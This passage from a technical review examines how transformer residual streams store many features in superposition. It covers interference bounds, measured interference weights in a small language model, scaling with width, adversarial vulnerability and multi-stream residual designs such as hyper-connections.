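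For a million features with 100 active, the normal approximation requires about 13,100 dimensions and the proven bound requires 15,300, which suggests that the bound isn't very wasteful. The simulations confirm the arithmetic for random directions, but they didn't include trained directions or widths above 512, an eighth of 4,096.

### A hundred active features in 4,096 dimensions

A width of 4,096 falls well short of 15,300, but the bound requires every one of a million readings to be within 0.5. A model may manage with a few errors, so it helps to count them. With k = 100, the interference has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or 0.156. Li and colleagues show that for random directions the readings of inactive features are independent and exactly normal once the length of x is known, which makes the counts easy to estimate. Suppose all active features have the value 1, and the model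 counts a feature as present if its reading exceeds a threshold:

| Threshold | False detections among a million features | Active features missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 690 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 62 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 10 |

With the threshold at the midpoint, false detections outnumber true ones by about seven to one. Raising it to 0.7 leaves about four false detections and 97 true ones. As with the ANDs of pairs, the best threshold is above the midpoint. Detecting all the features without error on 99% of inputs would take about 9,200 dimensions, with a threshold near 0.6. With 4,096 dimensions, the same accuracy is possible for up to about 46 active features.

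These figures assume that active features are equally strong. A feature with the value 0.5 would fall below a threshold of 0.7 about 90% of the time. A trained model could do better by giving important features longer vectors or smaller overlaps.

To allow for noise, Vompa's theorem reserves a share α of the permitted error, which leaves (1 − α)ε for interference and multiplies the required width by 1/(1 − α)². Splitting the error evenly raises the width for k = 100 to more than 60,000. It also limits normally distributed noise to a standard deviation of about 0.04 in each coordinate. Reserving separate shares is stricter than necessary, because noise and interference rarely peak together. If they are independent, their variances add to k/d + σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. With σ = 0.1, the threshold of 0.7 would give about 80 false detections instead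 of 4, and 5 misses instead of 3.

Weakly active features can act like noise. In Vompa's proof, the variance of the interference depends on the sum of the squared feature values, so a hundred features of value 0.1 interfere as much as one feature of value 1. About 4,100 of these weak features would produce the extra interference in this example. So the k in these calculations is best understood as an effective number of features, in which strong features count for much more than weak ones.

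### What one layer has to read

At a width of 4,096, an MLP layer reads 16,384 directions, and the queries, keys and values of a typical attention layer together read about 12,000. Replacing a million features with 16,384 in Vompa's formula raises the permitted number of active features only from 26 to 34, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of directions read.

The limit on readings has a larger effect on the number of errors. If each of the 16,384 neurons reads a different feature and 100 features are active in total, a threshold of 0.7 produces a false detection somewhere in the layer on about one token in 16. A threshold of 0.5 produces about 11 false detections per token across the layer.

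Rare features still need the higher threshold. If a feature is active on 0.01% of tokens, only about 13% of its neuron's firings are correct at a threshold of 0.5, compared with about 96% at 0.7.

Different layers can also read different features. An early layer may need to identify which surname a token belongs to, while a later one may only need to detect that it belongs to a surname, which can be a feature with its own direction. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) describes the weights of attention and MLP layers as collections of feature probes, but notes that a single weight vector may read a combination of features. In that case, apparent interference between two features may be the combination the neuron needs.

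### Decoding over several layers

A model could also correct its readings over several layers. A standard method for this, called iterative soft thresholding, rebuilds the vector from its current estimates, reads the features from whatever those estimates leave unexplained, and adds the results to the estimates. It then sets small values to zero and repeats. For features that are never negative, a simple version is

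new z = ReLU(z + Aᵀ(x − Az))

The three directions at 120 degrees show how much this can help. With values of 1 and 0.25 for features 1 and 2, a single linear step and a ReLU lose feature 2, but further steps recover it:

| Step | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0 |
| True value | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

Feature 2 reappears in the second step because by then the method has subtracted most of the interference from feature 1. More steps bring the estimates as close to the true values as desired, even though each step uses only fixed dot products and a ReLU.

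Transformers can carry out this kind of procedure. In *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) construct a transformer in which each attention layer computes the correction and the following MLP layer applies the threshold. Its error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. They also trained 12-layer transformers on problems with 10 measurements and 20 unknowns, 3 of them nonzero. These models made better predictions than standard iterative methods with a fixed update rule.

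Vompa concludes that language models can decode their features nonlinearly, and could therefore pack them more densely than linear readings allow, but the evidence for this is weaker than it seems. In the work of Liu and colleagues, the sparse recovery problem is in the prompt, with the measurements spread over many tokens. The model keeps its current estimate of every unknown in separate coordinates, so the stream has 42 dimensions for 20 unknowns. A model with a million features and 4,096 dimensions has no room for that, so it would have to keep its estimates in superposition too, and they would interfere with each other.

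The convergence theorem also requires the number of measurements to grow with the square of the number of nonzero values. It therefore doesn't prove that a transformer can reach the k log m efficiency of the best nonlinear decoders, although the trained models worked with few measurements.

Vompa also compared one-step and iterative sparse autoencoders on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model. Replacing the model's activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction raises its prediction loss. The increase was 0.100 for a one-step encoder and 0.041 for one that finds features one at a time, subtracting each before looking for the next. For a different iterative encoder, which corrected all its estimates together, the smallest increase was 0.098, and with 16 rounds of correction it did worse than the one-step encoder. The best result suggests that a single linear step misses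 information that matters to the model, but it doesn't show that the model's own layers recover that information by a similar search.

### When interference helps

So far, interference has been an error to cancel or filter out. But if two features usually occur together, each is evidence for the other, and an overlap between them can make both readings more accurate. Suppose two features share a single dimension, both with the direction 0.71 (which is 1/√2), and the model uses the same number as the probe. Each reading is then half the sum of the two values:

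| Active features | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1 |
| only feature 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the two features always occur together, both can be read perfectly from one dimension, even though half of each reading comes from interference. More generally, if correlations confine the feature values to a d-dimensional subspace, a linear decoder can recover all of them however large m is.

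Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, tested whether networks learn such arrangements from real text. They used the 2022 toy network, but replaced its artificial features with the presence or absence of 10,000 common words in Wikipedia passages. The network learned similar directions for words that occur together, so "December" contributes to the reading of "Christmas". For some words, reconstruction depended almost entirely on these contributions from related words. The network reconstructed "Beatles" very poorly when it was the only word in the input. In real passages containing "Beatles", interference from related words improved its reconstruction 81% of the time. A ReLU with a negative bias suppressed false detections in similar passages without the word.

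The network treated only some words this way. In one version with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, but another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder. Helpful overlaps were most prominent when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights.

The arrangement could make readings of rare combinations less accurate than random directions would. In the two-feature example, a feature that appears without its usual partner reads 0.5, and so does the absent partner. With random directions at a large width, they would read close to 1 and 0. Prieto and colleagues note that interference will match the signal less well on inputs whose correlations differ from those in the training data, but they didn't test unfamiliar combinations directly. Their experiments also used a small network that reproduces word lists. The evidence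 from language models is indirect. Related features cluster together, and the months form a circle, as they do in the small network.

Vompa's bound assumes that overlaps are unrelated to which features are active. If Prieto and colleagues are right about language models, that assumption is too pessimistic for familiar combinations of features and may be too optimistic for unfamiliar ones.

### How many features are active?

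Whether 4,096 dimensions are enough depends mostly on k. The total number of features, m, matters much less. In Vompa's formula, raising m from 100,000 to a billion lowers the permitted number of active features only from 30 to 19. The number of errors, however, rises very steeply with k. For a million features of equal strength and a threshold of 0.7:

| Active features | False detections | Active features missed |
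|---|---|---|
| 50 | almost none | 0.2 |
| 100 | 4 | 3 |
| 200 | 770 | 17 |
| 400 | 12,500 | 67 |

Nobody has measured k reliably in a large language model. An early attempt, *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023), decomposed activations into sparse sums of learned directions. It estimated k by adding up the strengths of the active features relative to the strongest one, with a penalty for reconstruction error. On artificial data, the estimate matched the true k up to about 20 and then levelled off. The estimates for the token embeddings of several small models, including GPT-2, fell within this reliable range, but no layer has yet added anything to those vectors. In small BERT models, an older type of transformer, the middle layers had more active features than the first and last.

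Sparse autoencoders give larger counts of active features, but the researcher largely sets these counts in advance. Vompa's autoencoders for Qwen3-4B allowed 32 active features per token, and those that Borobia and colleagues examined for Pythia-160m allowed 64. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that an autoencoder mixes correlated features together if this number is too low, and that it is too low in most commonly used autoencoders. The true k is therefore probably higher than these settings, but weak features should count for less, which lowers the effective number. A plausible range is a few dozen to a few hundred, and at a width of 4,096, linear reading falls from nearly perfect to very poor as the number rises through that range.

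Estimates of m are even less certain. Shi and colleagues point out that "how many features does a model have?" has several answers, because a model may be able to represent more features than it can read together or compute. They also note that researchers choose an autoencoder's size when they train it, so its size isn't a count of the model's features.

Guha uses the overlaps between token embeddings to estimate a ceiling on how many directions can fit. For Llama 2 7B, which has a width of 4,096, Guha takes 0.0645 as the largest overlap the model tolerates between unrelated directions and estimates that about 40 million could fit. This is a long extrapolation, because the formula comes from experiments with at most 32,000 vectors. The estimate also depends heavily on the tolerated overlap. At a width of 8,192, raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.09 increases the estimate from 240 million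 to 200 trillion. Guha stresses that the ceiling concerns what is geometrically possible, not what a model has learned. It also considers only pairs of directions, so it doesn't measure how many features can be active together.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) say the true number of features, m, is unknown and probably very large. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features found by the 4,096-feature autoencoders had matches in every larger one. This suggests that larger autoencoders mostly add rarer features to the common ones, and that the features aren't just products of the chosen size. If that pattern continues, m could be far above 131,072, but this would barely change the required width unless k grew too.

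## Interference measured inside trained models

The calculations so far rest on assumptions about how many features are active and how their directions are arranged. In a trained model, researchers can test interference more directly by deleting a single overlap between what one component writes and what another reads, then checking whether the predictions get better or worse. A team at Anthropic did this for a small language model and found many useless or harmful overlaps, most of which hardly affect the output.

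### Virtual weights and interference weights

If one component writes to the residual stream along a vector a and another reads with a vector b, then b · a measures how strongly the first directly affects the second. Researchers call this product a virtual weight because it works like a weight connecting the two, although the model doesn't store it. Every overlap bᵢ · aⱼ in the formula for interference is a virtual weight.

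Training can't set virtual weights independently. In a model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a stream of width 256, each token has an embedding, which writes it to the stream, and an output vector, which reads the final stream to give the token a score (a logit) as a candidate for the next token. Each pair of an embedding and an output vector has a virtual weight, so there are about 16.8 million virtual weights, but the vectors contain only 2.1 million numbers. Changing one embedding changes up to 4,096 virtual weights at once, so some connections exist only as side effects of others.

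*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these side effects interference weights and considers two definitions. The first defines interference as the difference between each virtual weight and the value it would have if the network had room for every feature. The second counts a weight as interference if deleting it lowers the loss (the error that training minimises) or leaves it unchanged.

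The first test used the toy network of 2022, which has 100 features in 20 dimensions. The network should copy its input, so the useful virtual weights are those from each feature to itself. In two training runs from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

In this network, a weight's size is a good guide to whether it is useful. Olah and colleagues also gave a network a harder task, in which each output depended on a random selection of inputs, and put 128 features in 16 dimensions. Some interference weights were then as large as useful ones, so size was no longer a good guide. They describe the work as very preliminary and ask readers to treat it like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

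### A one-layer transformer with 331 million connections

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a transformer trained on English text and code. The model has 2.9 million parameters, a width of 256, one attention layer with four heads, and one MLP layer with 1,024 neurons. It has no normalisation, so each virtual weight is the same on every input.

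Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The team therefore trained a transcoder, a small network that takes the same input as the MLP layer and predicts its output using 4,096 features that are easier to interpret. They kept the transcoder's prediction errors as a separate correction. Writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and output scores gave about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 for each original parameter:

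| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Tokens and positions to output scores, directly | 21 million |
| Tokens and positions to MLP features, directly | 21 million |
| MLP features to output scores | 17 million |
| Tokens and positions to output scores, through attention | 84 million |
| Tokens and positions to MLP features, through attention | 84 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions, in attention scores | 105 million |

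The team measured two properties of these weights. Effectiveness is how much deleting a weight changes the model's predicted probabilities, for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much deleting it raises the loss on average, so harmful weights have negative helpfulness. Both are in nats, the usual unit of loss. A rise of 0.01 nats in loss means the model gives the correct token about 1% less probability, as a geometric average.

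For a weight w that leads directly to a token's output score, the team estimates effectiveness as

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source (1 if the source is a token that is present) and p is the probability the model gives to the target token. This shows how a large weight can have little effect. A weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of one in a million contributes 0.000002 when its source is present. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 20% contributes 0.08, which is 40,000 times as much.

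### From "IN" to "utions"

The team's main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After the piece "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", although no single part of the model ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current token and position gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention layer to "ely" and the MLP layer to "ATION". But "E" scores fairly well in all three and has the highest total when the scores are added.

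The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight's only effect there is to take probability away from the correct token. Nothing in training would make this weight large if the model could set each virtual weight separately. Its large size presumably results from fitting 4,096 tokens into 256 dimensions.

The weight does very little harm, because other parts of the model lower the score of "utions" enough to make it very unlikely. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranked by effectiveness, the top two continuations are "T" and "E", which both make sense in capitalised text.

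The limit on the harm follows from the team's formula for helpfulness. If a weight w promotes a wrong token that ends up with probability p, deleting the weight changes the loss by

ln(1 − p(1 − e⁻ʷ))

The loss can fall by at most −ln(1 − p), however large w is. This limit is close to p when p is small, so a wrong connection to the output adds almost nothing to the loss if the rest of the model makes the wrong token unlikely enough.

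The contributions of large virtual weights can also cancel before they reach the output. One MLP feature responds to line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive inputs come from the token's position in the text. Position reaches the feature both directly and through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount. Anyone who looked only at the largest direct weights would conclude that the feature detects position.

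### How much the model tolerates

Turner and colleagues deleted virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

| Share of virtual weights deleted | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

The model's loss is 4.9 nats lower than if it assigned every token equal probability. Deleting 85% of the connections removes 1% to 2% of that improvement. Performance is much worse when only 1% of the connections remain, which is about as many connections as the model has parameters.

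The most effective weights are nearly all helpful. In each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one in the team's sample. The moderately effective weights are a mix of helpful and harmful, and the least effective make almost no difference. Training seems to have corrected the connections that matter most to the predictions and left many others uncorrected.

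But many small harms can add up. The team also estimated how helpful 7,765 randomly chosen weights were on a billion tokens of text. About 48% were helpful on average and about 40% were harmful, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The total harm was about 8% of the total help. Scaled to all 331 million weights, this comes to roughly 0.5 nats of harm and 6 nats of help.

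This estimate is very rough, because it assumes that the effects of deleting single weights add up, and because measurement noise makes some neutral weights look harmful. Still, it suggests that interference could do noticeable harm in total even if nearly every interference weight has a negligible effect on its own. Turner and colleagues didn't test deleting all the harmful weights together. Training couldn't remove only those weights, because any change to the model's real parameters would also alter helpful connections.

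Some of the harm may also come from too little training, since the loss was still falling when training stopped. On the other hand, deleting existing connections can't reveal useful connections the model never formed for lack of room, so the full harm from a narrow stream could be greater than what was measured.

### What one small layer leaves open

The clearest examples of interference involve output scores, where a wrong connection competes with everything else the model computes. Interference between layers may be harder to contain, because a false reading can activate a feature that later layers use. The one-layer model includes some reading between layers, since its MLP layer reads what the attention layer wrote. Connections to MLP features and attention scores were generally less effective than connections to the output, but they showed the same pattern of helpful and harmful weights.

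One layer can't show whether small errors accumulate over dozens of layers or whether later layers correct them. The direct path from "IN" to the output also carries only two active inputs, a token and a position, while a middle layer of a large model may read dozens or hundreds of features at once. Some apparent interference may come from the transcoder itself, because several of its features respond to unrelated things. This problem doesn't affect the "utions" example, which involves only tokens.

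Both measures are averages over text like the training data, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar inputs. If two features never occur together in that text, a virtual weight between them can be large and still have no measured effect. Turner and colleagues note that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger Anthropic model, many virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens because the features they connect were never active together. Such a weight could affect the output if a new input activated both features, so the good pruning results don't rule out interference as a cause of errors on new combinations of features.

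### Does interference explain why wider models do better?

Language models' loss falls in a regular way as they grow. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* attributes part of this pattern to interference between features. When features greatly outnumber the model's dimensions and their directions are spread evenly, the squared overlap between two features averages about 1/d, where d is the model's width, as it does for random directions. In a toy network with a squared-error loss, an active feature adds an error of about this size to the reading of each other feature. The loss should therefore be proportional to 1/d, so doubling the width should halve it.

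The toy network had 10,240 features and a width, d, of between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. When it represented all the features, the loss fell as 1/d raised to a power of 0.89 to 1.01, under three different assumptions about how common each feature was. The loss also grew in proportion to the average number of active features. Both results match the typical-case calculations, in which the variance of a reading's error is about k/d. When the network instead dropped the rarer features to avoid overlap, its loss was higher, and how fast it fell with width depended on how common the dropped features were.

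The loss falls faster than 1/d if the most common features are far more common than the rest, but tokens in ordinary text don't seem to be distributed that unevenly.

To test the idea on real models, the study examined four families of open models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. It treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured the overlaps between output vectors. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/d, though with a lot of scatter. The study then fitted the loss with the formula

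loss = C/d^α + a constant for each model family and dataset

and found α = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. On this estimate, doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on model size.

Shi and colleagues object that the overlap measurements cover only the output vectors, which read the stream after the last layer. Nobody measured interference when attention and MLP layers read from earlier layers. The output vectors linearly read far more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the result is relevant to linear reading in general, but it can't show how well layers read from one another.

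The fitted exponent can't identify the cause either, because wider models are usually deeper too. In the four families, the number of parameters grows roughly as d to the power 2.5. According to the study, processing in the layers should also contribute loss, which should fall at a similar rate as models grow. The study also mentions an older theory in which averaging independent errors produces a loss proportional to 1/d, but that theory applies mainly to models with more capacity than they need.

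Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, try to separate the effects of width and depth. They write the loss as the sum of a training term, a term proportional to 1/width, a term proportional to 1/depth and a constant. The formula fits well for Pythia, a family of open models, and for Chinchilla, a family DeepMind trained to study scaling. But they estimated the last three terms for Pythia from only six models, and they consider the evidence on width and depth weaker there.

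If the formula is right, width accounts for a third of the avoidable loss in a model that makes the best use of its computing budget. That share follows from the assumed exponents, so it isn't a separate measurement of interference. Liu and Gore also describe the more common view, that loss falls regularly because models learn common patterns first and rarer ones later. Interference is a plausible reason width helps, but a smooth loss curve isn't enough to confirm it. A better test would change only the width of the residual stream.

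### Adversarial examples

Stronger evidence that interference can change a model's output comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. Gorton and Lewis point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that a negative bias can suppress ordinary interference, but not interference that an attacker has arranged to add up.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied small networks that had to represent more classes than they had dimensions. They used the overlaps between the class directions to predict which small change to an input should be most damaging, then searched for damaging changes with a standard method that didn't use this information. The predicted changes closely matched the ones the search found, with cosine similarities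 of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

They also found that networks with similar overlaps had similar weaknesses. When the training data didn't determine how the networks arranged the classes, attacks designed for one network worked on another only 5% of the time. When correlations in the data led the networks to nearly the same arrangement, the attacks worked 98% of the time.

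Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. They tested whether the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the correct one and the attacker's target. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for ten classes, and 0.16 when it had ten. In classifiers without the narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) made the network use fewer dimensions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

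The experiments on small networks show that interference is enough to cause errors. The evidence from image classifiers is less direct, because it consists of correlations and the two-dimensional version classified only 59% of normal images correctly. Stevinson and colleagues say that adversarial examples can also arise without interference. Like the scaling study, theirs measured overlaps at the output and left the intermediate layers for future work.

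Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that superposition may be a main cause of adversarial examples. Shi and colleagues consider this unresolved. Gorton and Lewis found that training toy networks against attacks reduced the number of features per dimension. Another group estimated the number of features differently and found that it sometimes rose as networks became more robust.

Like the worst-case theorems, these attacks concern the inputs on which interference does the most damage. They show that interference can change a model's output, but not how often it does so when a normal input combines familiar features in a new way.

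## Experiments that widen the residual stream

If a narrow residual stream limits what later layers can read, widening it should help even if the layers stay the same. Widening the stream in an ordinary transformer can't test this, because it also enlarges every attention and MLP layer that reads the stream. That is one reason it is hard to interpret how loss scales with width. Hyper-connections come closer to a clean test because they give each token several residual streams and leave the layers almost unchanged.

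### Several streams, one input

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, introduced the method at ByteDance. Each token has n streams, x₁ to xₙ, each of the usual length d, and all of them start as copies of the token's embedding. A layer F reads one weighted sum of the streams and adds its output back to each stream with a separate weight:

u = p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ

new xᵢ = rᵢ₁x₁ + … + rᵢₙxₙ + qᵢ F(u)

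The p's are read weights, the q's are write weights, and the r's mix the streams. Each layer learns its own set. In the dynamic version, a small extra computation also adjusts the weights for each token. After the last layer, the model adds up the streams and makes its prediction as usual. With n = 1 and every weight equal to 1, this is an ordinary transformer.

Four streams hold 4d numbers per token, but F still receives and returns d numbers, so its weight matrices don't grow. In a 7-billion-parameter model, four dynamic streams added about 0.02% to the parameters and 0.15% to the computation.

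Widening the residual stream also slows training because more numbers have to move in and out of memory. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, count about 3d numbers moved per token and layer to maintain one stream and about 34d to maintain four, where d is the width of one stream. Using four streams slowed their training by 6.7% with specially written code. Zeitoun, Torroba-Hennigen and Kim (2026), in *Hyperloop Transformers*, found that training speed fell by 35% to 40% with a straightforward implementation.

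### Lower loss in language models

Zhu and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Validation loss fell from 2.811 in the ordinary model to 2.802 with two streams, 2.781 with four and 2.778 with eight. A single stream with learned weights gave 2.819, slightly worse than the ordinary model.

The mixing weights caused problems at larger scales. In a 27-billion-parameter model, Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek found that the successive mixing matrices could together amplify a signal up to 3,000 times, and the loss jumped partway through training. Their manifold-constrained version (mHC) requires the mixing weights to be nonnegative and every row and column of the matrix to sum to 1. Before the layer's output is added, each new stream is therefore a weighted average of the old ones, and the average over all streams stays the same. Multiplying such matrices gives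 another matrix of the same kind, so the mixing can't amplify the signal, however many layers it passes through. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large released model that uses this version.

Other groups have since compared one stream with four. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) used mHC in a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its MLP weights for each token. *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler version without mixing. The losses are comparable only within a row, because the training data differ between rows.

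| Model | Training tokens | Loss, one stream | Loss, four streams | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 430 million parameters | 50 billion | 2.071 | 2.035 | Li and colleagues |
| 1.2 billion | 500 billion | 2.811 | 2.781 | Zhu and colleagues |
| 6.9 billion | 500 billion | 2.581 | 2.559 | Zhu and colleagues |
| 13 billion, mixture of experts | 192 billion | 1.705 | 1.690 | Li and colleagues |
| 25 billion, mixture of experts | 560 billion | 1.617 | 1.594 | Qwen Team |

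The gains are modest but consistent, between about 0.015 and 0.036. The Qwen Team also compared several ways of using the four streams in its 25-billion-parameter model:

| Residual stream | Loss | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| One stream | 1.617 | 50.9 |
| Four streams, same weights for every token | 1.596 | 52.5 |
| Four streams, weights adjusted for each token | 1.594 | 54.5 |
| Four streams, separate read weight for each coordinate, no mixing | 1.590 | 54.7 |

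The simplest of these changes produced most of the fall in loss, although adjusting the weights for each token improved the benchmark scores more. In an even simpler design, each layer had four learned read weights and wrote to only one stream, with layers taking the streams in turn. This lowered the loss by about 0.01 over 400 billion tokens.

Extra streams don't always help, though. Zhu and colleagues tested two older methods that double the stored state, AltUp and ResiDual, and both started well but ended up worse than the ordinary model.

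### More storage, but the same reading width

Suppose a token has two streams, and earlier layers have written feature A to the first and feature B to the second, both along the same direction a. A layer with read weights (1, 0) receives only A, and a layer with weights (0, 1) receives only B. Neither suffers any interference. But a layer that needs both features receives

u = (p₁z_A + p₂z_B) a

which is a single number times a, and no probe can recover two values from it. Adding a stream has doubled the storage without widening what any one layer reads.

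The limits on linear reading therefore still apply to the layer's input with width d, not nd. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about features spread over several layers. The bounds concern recovery from a single vector, so using a larger width requires specifying the joint representation first.

Hyper-connections could still reduce interference by weakening some features in a layer's input. In the earlier example of 100 active features in 4,096 dimensions, the typical interference was 0.156. If half of those features are in streams that the layer reads at a fifth of full strength, the interference falls to about 0.11. Lower loss is therefore consistent with interference being a problem, but it could equally come from giving layers more useful inputs.

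The weights show what several streams add. Li and colleagues write a layer's input as a weighted sum of all earlier layers' outputs. Without mixing, layer ℓ receives the output of layer j with weight

α(ℓ, j) = p₁(ℓ)q₁(j) + … + pₙ(ℓ)qₙ(j)

In an ordinary transformer, α, the weight on layer j's output in layer ℓ's input, is always 1. With one stream and learned weights, α is p(ℓ)q(j), so all later layers receive the earlier outputs in the same proportions. This may explain why this setup brought no gain. With several streams, one layer can give more weight to early outputs while another gives more to recent ones.

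Xie and colleagues attribute 0.022 of a total improvement of 0.027 to learned mixing weights, while the Qwen Team found that mixing added almost nothing. Their different starting points help explain this apparent disagreement. Xie and colleagues started from streams with equal, fixed read and write weights and no mixing. Such streams remain identical copies, so learned mixing was the first change that let them differ. In the Qwen model, the learned reads and writes already let the streams differ before mixing was added.

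Even when the streams can differ, n streams may hold much less than n times as much information as one. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a 781-million-parameter model with four mHC streams. When they set two streams to zero, restoring one of them undid between 58% and 84% of the damage to the predictions, depending on the pair and averaged over layers. They found no pair in which the model needed both streams. The result suggests a lot of duplication, although the model was fairly weak and zeroing a stream is an unnatural change.

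### Diminishing returns beyond four streams

*xHC* (2026) gives two reasons why using more than four streams helps so little. Each layer writes the same output vector to every stream with different weights, so additional streams become increasingly redundant. Computation also grows with n³, because each of the n² mixing weights depends on all nd stored numbers. In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, going from 4 to 16 mHC streams lowered the loss by only 0.006 and raised training computation by 32%.

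To test the explanation about writing, the study gave the MLP layers more to write by adding features computed from their outputs at neighbouring tokens. Each stream could combine these features using its own weights. In a 10-billion-parameter model with 16 streams, this lowered the loss from 1.998 to 1.984, compared with 2.004 for four ordinary mHC streams and 2.029 for a single stream. Updating only 4 of the 16 streams at each layer gave a loss of 1.983 and cut the extra computation from 20.1% to 3.3%.

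The added features contain new information, so they might have helped even without extra streams. However, their benefit grew as the number of streams rose from 4 to 16, which supports the idea that a single written vector was limiting the larger models. This design still gives each layer one d-dimensional input, so it doesn't test the effect of a wider input.

### Giving each layer wider access

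Grouped Hyper-Connections (GHC), which Li and colleagues introduced in November 2026, do test it. They split each layer into groups of attention heads or neurons. Group g reads its own combination of the streams and produces its own output:

u_g = p_g₁x₁ + … + p_gₙxₙ

new xᵢ = xᵢ + q₁ᵢF₁(u₁) + … + q_rᵢF_r(u_r)

With r groups, the layer as a whole receives up to r different vectors of length d. The total number of neurons and heads stays the same, and the amount of computation barely changes. In the example with features A and B, one group could use the weights (1, 0) and another (0, 1), so the layer would receive both features without interference.

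If narrow access was the obstacle, extra streams should help more once the layers have wider access. Li and colleagues found this in the 430-million-parameter model:

| Access to the streams | Loss with 4 streams | Loss with 8 streams | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input and one output per layer | 2.0351 | 2.0323 | 0.0028 |
| Eight groups with separate inputs and outputs | 2.0161 | 1.9966 | 0.0195 |

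Doubling the number of residual streams helped about seven times as much when layers had wider access to them. This is the best evidence so far that language models benefit from reading more of the residual state at once, and it fits the idea that a single d-dimensional input is a bottleneck.

But GHC also widens writing, and it allows negative weights, so a group can subtract one stream from another. Of the 0.019 improvement at four streams, about 0.003 came from the new type of weight and 0.016 from the groups. Giving the groups separate outputs but a shared input produced 0.007 of the 0.016, and separate inputs added the remaining 0.0095. Nobody tested separate inputs with a shared output, so the exact split between inputs and outputs could depend on the order of the changes.

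With only four streams, eight groups did better than four (2.0161 versus 2.0222). Four groups can together already receive all the stored numbers, so the further gain must have another source. Li and colleagues suggest that each smaller group can receive a combination better suited to its task. Wider access and more selective access therefore both seem to matter, and the experiments don't fully separate their effects. Even under GHC, each neuron still takes its dot products with a vector of length d.

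### When the stream has to carry noise

*Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (Liang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) varied how much the residual stream had to store in transformers that turn random noise into images step by step. At each step, the network can predict either the clean image or the "velocity", which is the clean image minus the noise. Each can be converted into the other, but to predict the velocity, the network has to carry detailed information about the noise through every layer to the output.

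Each patch of an image contained 768 numbers. For clean patches, 8 directions accounted for 90% of the variation, while the velocity needed 668. Liang and colleagues then replaced the single stream with four mHC streams, leaving the parameters and computation almost unchanged. They measured quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better:

| Prediction | FID, one stream | FID, four streams |
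|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 139.8 | 25.4 |
| Clean image | 10.2 | 9.8 |

Widening the residual stream greatly improved the network that had to preserve the noise but barely affected the one that didn't. A general improvement in training would be unlikely to help one so much more than the other. Two further tests support the storage explanation. Adding a learned connection that carried the noisy input straight to the output also greatly improved velocity prediction, giving an FID of 9.99. Giving each of the four streams its own quarter of the patch to store and predict lowered the FID from 25.4 to 13.2 at the same total width.

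The contrast was smaller when the network generated compressed image features instead of pixels. Using four streams then improved velocity prediction from 16.6 to 4.0 and also improved clean prediction from 5.5 to 3.9.

This is good evidence that a residual stream can run out of capacity, but random noise is a special case. It varies in nearly every direction at once, so it isn't sparse and a network can't use superposition to store it in fewer dimensions. The results show a shortage of dimensions, which is different from interference among many rarely active features.

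### Easier training or better access to early layers

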